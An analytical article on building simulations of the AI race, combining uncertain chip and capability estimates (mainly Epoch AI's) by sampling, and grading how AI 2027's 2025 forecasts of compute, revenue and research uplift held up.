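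A follower can close part of the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for its weak results on cyber exploits. Distillation could have this effect because American companies block dangerous requests to their public models, which leaves few answers of that kind to copy. Skill may also explain the speed of Chinese projects. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest assumption is that Z.ai is very good at its work, having built models in this line since 2021.

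Distillation works gradually, so a simulation can represent it as Gan's model does, by closing a fixed share of the gap each month. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so keeping a model private stops it.

Stealing a model's weights would narrow the gap immediately. Suppose a follower is 8 points behind the leader's public model, and the leader's private model is 5 points better than the public one. If the follower steals the public model's weights, its gap falls from 13 points to 5. If it steals the private model's weights, the gap falls to zero. The simulation should treat theft as a rare event with its own monthly probability, and set the follower's capability to that of the stolen model when it happens. The gap would then grow again if the follower had fewer chips than the leader to run the model and train a successor.

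## How are uncertain estimates combined, and how well have earlier ones held up?

A simulation needs one starting value for each project's chips, capability, research share and distance from the leader, all for the same day. Because the estimates are ranges, modelers usually run the simulation thousands of times, each time with a complete set of starting values drawn from those ranges. The spread of the results then reflects how uncertain the starting point is.

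### Building one possible present

The estimates are rarely for the same date. Epoch AI's chip counts for the five American projects are for the end of 2025, its estimate of the gap between open and closed models is from May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's index score is from September. The modeller first has to adjust them all to the scenario's start date, using growth rates that are also uncertain.

Then the modeller draws a value for each quantity. Some errors affect several estimates, so each run should draw these once and use the same value everywhere. One example is the installation lag, which Epoch AI puts between half a quarter and two quarters. About 88% of Google's chips were working at the end of 2025 if the lag was short, and about 55% if it was long. With the other inputs at their medians, that gives DeepMind 2.0 million or 1.3 million H100e. The lag also determines how many chips were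 working worldwide, about 18 million or 12 million. DeepMind's share of the world's working chips is 10% or 11% in both cases. But if a run draws the lag separately for Google and for the world, the share can come out as 17% or 7%, which no single lag would produce.

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic may also share an error, because both power figures come from OpenAI. If OpenAI's figure for itself includes cooling, its figure for Anthropic probably does too, in which case both companies have fewer chips than Epoch AI's medians imply. Drawing independently from the two published intervals puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in about 8% of runs. That share is probably too high, because some of those runs lower OpenAI's total to account for cooling without lowering Anthropic's.

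Some estimates are only partly linked. Epoch AI draws DeepMind's share of Google's cloud chips and its share of Google's internal chips with a correlation of 50%, so a run with a high value for one usually has a high value for the other. It draws Google's stocks of TPUs and Nvidia chips independently, which it acknowledges is a simplification. An error in Google's total would shift both estimates in the same direction, while a decision to buy more TPUs might mean buying fewer Nvidia chips.

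### Combinations that cannot happen

Some draws contradict each other even if each is plausible alone. On 1 December 2026, SpaceXAI could have had 1.5 million H100e only if SpaceX had about 2.8 million in total, because customers' contracts could take 1.3 million. If a run sets SpaceX's total at 2.1 million, in line with Epoch AI's forecast, and customers receive their full contracted amount, SpaceXAI has at most 0.8 million. The easiest way to avoid such contradictions is to draw the owner's total and the rentals, then subtract to get the rest.

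Where subtraction isn't possible, the modeller can discard the run and draw again. The most obvious test is whether the projects together use more chips than are working. They never do at the start date, 1 December 2026, because the upper ends of the five projects' ranges add up to 22.5 million H100e and at least 29 million were working. But if all five projects grew fourfold over the next year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would need 90 million H100e and only about 73 million would be working. The simulation therefore has to repeat the test every month.

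Discarding runs also lowers the remaining estimates, because it removes mostly high values, and it affects the least certain projects most. This is usually better than scaling every project down by the same percentage, which would change SpaceXAI's well-documented chip count as much as the rough guess for Meta. If the test removes a large share of the runs, however, the inputs probably contradict each other, and the modeller should find out why.

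### OpenAI or DeepMind?

Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind, with 1.74 million H100e to 1.58 million. To find out how often OpenAI leads when both numbers vary, one can treat each as a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Errors are then symmetrical in proportion, so a value 1.5 times too high is as likely as one 1.5 times too low. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations of a bell curve, so

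standard deviation = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

OpenAI's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million gives a standard deviation of 0.17 in the natural logarithm, and DeepMind's interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million gives 0.28. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of √(0.17² + 0.28²), or 0.33. OpenAI's median is 1.74 million and DeepMind's is 1.58 million, so their logarithms differ by ln(1.74 ÷ 1.58), which is 0.096, or 0.29 standard deviations. OpenAI is therefore ahead in about 62% of draws.

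The 62% figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. OpenAI's interval extends further below the median than above it because its power figure may include cooling. Centring a lognormal on the middle of the interval instead of on the median lowers OpenAI's chance to 54%. Using the same installation lag for both companies has less effect, raising the 62% to about 63%.

A model that makes OpenAI the leader in every run therefore badly understates the uncertainty about who leads. It also leaves out how large the lead might be, since the 90% interval for OpenAI's computing power runs from 0.64 to 1.9 times DeepMind's. In scenarios where the leader slows down, DeepMind should be the leader in more than a third of the runs and able to draw on Google's reserve of chips.

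### One year later

Suppose each company's computing power grows either 2.5-fold in a year, like recent chip sales, or fourfold, like OpenAI's in recent years. Starting from the two medians, the results at the end of 2026 are:

| Growth of OpenAI | Growth of DeepMind | OpenAI, million H100e | DeepMind, million H100e | Chance that OpenAI is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 4.4 | 4.0 | 62% |
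| 4× | 4× | 7.0 | 6.3 | 62% |
| 4× | 2.5× | 7.0 | 4.0 | 96% |
| 2.5× | 4× | 4.4 | 6.3 | 13% |

After one year, the faster growth rate gives each company 1.6 times as many chips as the slower one. This gap is slightly smaller than the uncertainty in OpenAI's starting value, whose upper end is 1.75 times its lower end, and much smaller than the uncertainty in DeepMind's, where the ratio is 2.5. After two years, the gap grows to about 2.6 times, slightly more than the uncertainty in DeepMind's starting value.

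The starting values matter less for who leads. If the companies grow at different rates, one year is enough to make the leader nearly certain. If all four rows are equally likely, OpenAI's overall chance of leading is 58%, about the same as at the start, but most of the uncertainty now comes from growth. A modeller should therefore draw a growth rate for each project, with a shared part for the world's chip supply and a separate part for the project's own success in raising money and signing contracts.

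For OpenAI, newer evidence supports this range. By 1 December 2026, the two rates give 4.0 and 6.2 million H100e, close to the 4 to 6 million that its spending plan and outside power forecasts imply.

### When several methods estimate the same number

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e based on its disclosed power and 1.64 million (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million) based on its spending. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard way to combine them is to average their logarithms, weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation. This gives the power estimate 64% of the weight and yields a combined estimate of 1.70 million, with an interval of 1.36 to 2.13 million, about a fifth narrower than the power method's.

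Averaging works when both methods measure the same thing and neither is badly wrong. If one of them may be misconceived, it is safer to use a mixture, in which some runs use one method and the rest use the other. This preserves the disagreement between them. For the end of 2024, averaging would give OpenAI about 410,000 H100e, while a mixture would have many runs near the power estimate of 384,000 and others near the spending estimate of 506,000.

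In the August 2026 version of its model, AI Futures Project now uses a mixture of three methods to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the time horizon, one extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and one extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each method, and the coding speed-up gets the most.

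The three methods gave similar dates, which made Daniel Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards answers they already believed. Eli Lifland had also seen results from a simplified version of the coding method before choosing his inputs for it.

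### When a new disclosure arrives

When a company publishes a new figure, the modeller can reweight each stored version of the present by how well it fits that figure, without starting again. Versions that fit badly then count for little or nothing. Because each run draws shared errors only once, reweighting also corrects related estimates. For example, if good evidence showed that the installation lag was two quarters, DeepMind's median would fall from 1.58 million to about 1.3 million H100e, and the median for Meta's laboratory would fall from 1.0 million to about 0.8 million, even though neither company had disclosed anything.

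A disclosure far outside the earlier interval requires a larger correction, because it suggests that the method is less reliable than the modeller thought. Other estimates made the same way then need wider intervals too. One such disclosure was Amazon's count of its Trainium chips, which was little more than half of Epoch AI's first estimate.

An old estimate is still worth keeping after it has been revised. A useful record contains the number and its range, the definition, the date it describes and the date it was published. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. In May, its estimate for the same date was about 20 million. The later figure is the better starting point for a simulation today. But a test of how well a simulation would have worked in January has to start with 15 million, because nobody outside the industry knew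 about the other 5 million then.

Web pages can change without an obvious sign. An early copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project's post on its August forecasts, put the gap between American and Chinese models at about 4 months, but added that this seemed too short because it would mean a Chinese model already matched Claude Mythos Preview. The version on AI Futures Project's own blog gives about 7 months. The new figure is probably better, but a modeller who used the old figure and saved only a link could no longer explain where that figure came from.

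### How the chip estimates in *AI 2027* held up

Dean's compute supplement to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave point estimates for the end of 2024 that can now be tested against Epoch AI's later estimates, which draw on more evidence. Dean assumed that Google and Meta each used about 30% of their chips to develop advanced AI, so the table shows 30% of his totals for those two companies.

| End of 2024 | Dean, April 2025 (H100e) | Epoch AI, September 2026 (H100e, 90% interval) | Dean ÷ Epoch AI |
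| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 460,000 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 360,000 | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 540,000 | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.3 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 330,000 | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.3 |
| xAI | 200,000 | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 1.0 |

Four of the five estimates fall inside Epoch AI's intervals. The estimate for OpenAI may be more accurate than the comparison suggests, because Dean worked from reports of the company's costs, and Epoch AI's own spending method gives 506,000. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so the last column shows how far each estimate differs from a better-informed one, not from a known true value.

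Only Dean's estimate for Anthropic was clearly wrong. Dean thought that many of Anthropic's chips came from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had recently added. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those chips alone would equal about 260,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI now thinks Anthropic had in total. The most likely explanation is that Dean counted chips that Anthropic was not yet using.

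The Google and Meta estimates were too high for a different reason. Dean's estimate of each company's total stock was about a third higher than Epoch AI's. His 30% almost exactly matches what Epoch AI's figures imply after its allowance for uninstalled chips, because he left out the installation lag but assumed a smaller share for the laboratories, and the two differences cancelled out.

Dean gave no intervals, but his results suggest how wide they should have been. The typical disagreement in the table is a factor of about 1.36. If errors of that size followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval would need to extend by a factor of about 1.65 in each direction. Five cases are very few, but 1.65 is a reasonable minimum for a modeller's own estimates of this kind. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is narrower, extending by a factor of about 1.4.

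### World totals and plans

Dean also estimated the world's stock of AI chips, at 8.5 million H100e for the end of 2024 and 18 million for the end of 2025. Like Epoch AI's totals, these estimates count chips that makers have shipped, whether or not anyone has installed them. The right comparison for 2025 is therefore the 20 million sold. Comparing Dean's figure with the 12 to 18 million working could make it seem up to 50% too high.

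The two definitions of an H100e also differ slightly. Dean multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format it uses, so an older chip that can't do 8-bit calculations may count for twice as much as it does for Epoch AI. He also left out chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance, including Nvidia's H20 and Google's v5e, which Epoch AI counts. These differences work in opposite directions and probably change the total only a little.

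Dean's forecast of 18 million was only 10% below Epoch AI's estimate, which is impressive for a forecast made eight months ahead, but two errors partly offset each other. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, so Dean's starting value was about 27% too high. He then expected the stock to grow only 2.1-fold. A simulation that used his growth rate would have come close to the total at the end of 2025 but gone wrong in 2026.

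He forecast that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, which was also close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI. His least accurate forecast was for xAI. He expected it to gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025, for a total of 1.5 million, because it had announced about $30 billion of spending on servers. That total is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. This error and the case of Anthropic's Trainium cluster suggest that an estimate based on announcements needs a much wider range on the low side than one based on financial accounts.

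An earlier generation of models had a similar record. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew about 200% a year rather than the 30% they had assumed. Over five years, 200% annual growth compounds to a 243-fold gain, compared with less than fourfold at 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a paper about an old image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made. She had also said she was least sure of her estimate for algorithmic efficiency.

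### How the other predictions did

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with events up to early 2026. It estimates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The paces for valuation and research uplift come from comments by Kokotajlo and Lifland on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

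| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the forecast | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
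| R&D uplift | Higher than today's estimates | Estimated, not measured | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Several figures | – | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | Much larger than GPT-4.5's | Probably no larger | Hard to judge |

Averaged by category, progress ran at about 65% of the story's pace. The story has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and with that assumption its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

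Some of these grades depend as much on how progress was measured as on progress itself. The SWE-bench forecast looks poor, but about 16% of the problems have faulty checks, so 85% may have been close to the highest score a model could get honestly. Other forecasters, in a survey, also overshot, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cautions against reading much into the benchmark errors, because someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect high scores soon and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

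The two paces for time horizon come from the same data. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace it showed, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that was supposed to produce the graph. This is another reason to store forecasts as first published, together with any correction.

The very low grade for R&D uplift needs the most careful interpretation because it depends on the estimated starting value. In an invented example, a forecaster believes that the uplift is 1.3 and predicts 1.6 a year later. New evidence then shows that it was only 1.05 at the start, and the estimate a year later is 1.35. The uplift has risen by only 0.05 from the original starting value, 17% of the predicted pace, but by the full 0.3 from the corrected one. Kokotajlo describes this situation with the actual forecast. AI Futures Project explains that METR's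 trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI, came out only after *AI 2027*. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025, but the slope since then has been roughly what they expected.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project graded the story again and found progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, with 75% as its working figure. The two gradings covered different predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not show that progress sped up. The second grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which had done badly, and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power, which had mostly done well. Revenue had moved further ahead of the story's forecasts, and valuations had caught up with them by spring 2026.

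AI Futures Project could not grade some predictions. It skipped the one about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. It was also unsure whether any company had made a larger training run than GPT-4.5's, and could not say how AI agents fit into a security scale designed for human attackers. The first two gaps matter for a scenario model because its starting values would ideally include Chinese computing power and training-run size.

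The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raised the first grade from about 65% to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, since 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The forecasters explained their choice and published the details, but they were grading their own predictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions systematically compare influential models with outcomes, partly because the field has so few resolved forecasts to learn from.

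### Which better data would help most?

The same sampling can show where a better measurement would be worth the effort. DeepMind's estimate is the product of three inputs. Each input's squared standard deviation, on the logarithmic scale, shows how much it contributes:

| Input to the DeepMind estimate | Share of the uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| DeepMind's share of Google's working chips | 63% |
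| Share of Google's chips in operation | 25% |
| Number of chips Google owns | 12% |

If Google published DeepMind's share of its computing power, the estimated chance that OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind could move far from 62%. It would be about 97% if the share were 32%, and about 13% if it were 67%. A more accurate count of Google's chips would hardly change the estimate.

For forecasts of AI research, the most useful missing number is probably the present uplift. AI Futures Project's simplest model assumes that the coding uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The distance above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

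| Change | Months until an Automated Coder |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The range for the present uplift is wide because its ends come from very different evidence. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The upper end, a fourfold uplift, comes from Anthropic's survey of its own staff. Even the more moderate change of lowering the uplift estimate from 2 to 1.5 would add five months.

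The doubling time is less sensitive to exaggeration. If staff always report twice the true gain, both surveys are too high by the same factor and the growth between them is still correct. But Kokotajlo used surveys of different groups. The first covered 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and gave a median of 1.25, while the later one gave an average of 4.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds instead that the present level of automation matters less than the parameters that govern later progress. METR varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random, so the result doesn't depend on a single best guess for the rest. It also used a much narrower range for the present level, an uplift of 1.33 to 2, which probably explains part of the difference in ranking.

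Repeated trials with the same tasks, with and without AI, would help with both models. A single trial would narrow the range for present uplift. A series over successive AI models would show how fast uplift is growing, and eventually whether progress on software is getting harder. METR's pilot study could become such a series if it added a group that works without AI.
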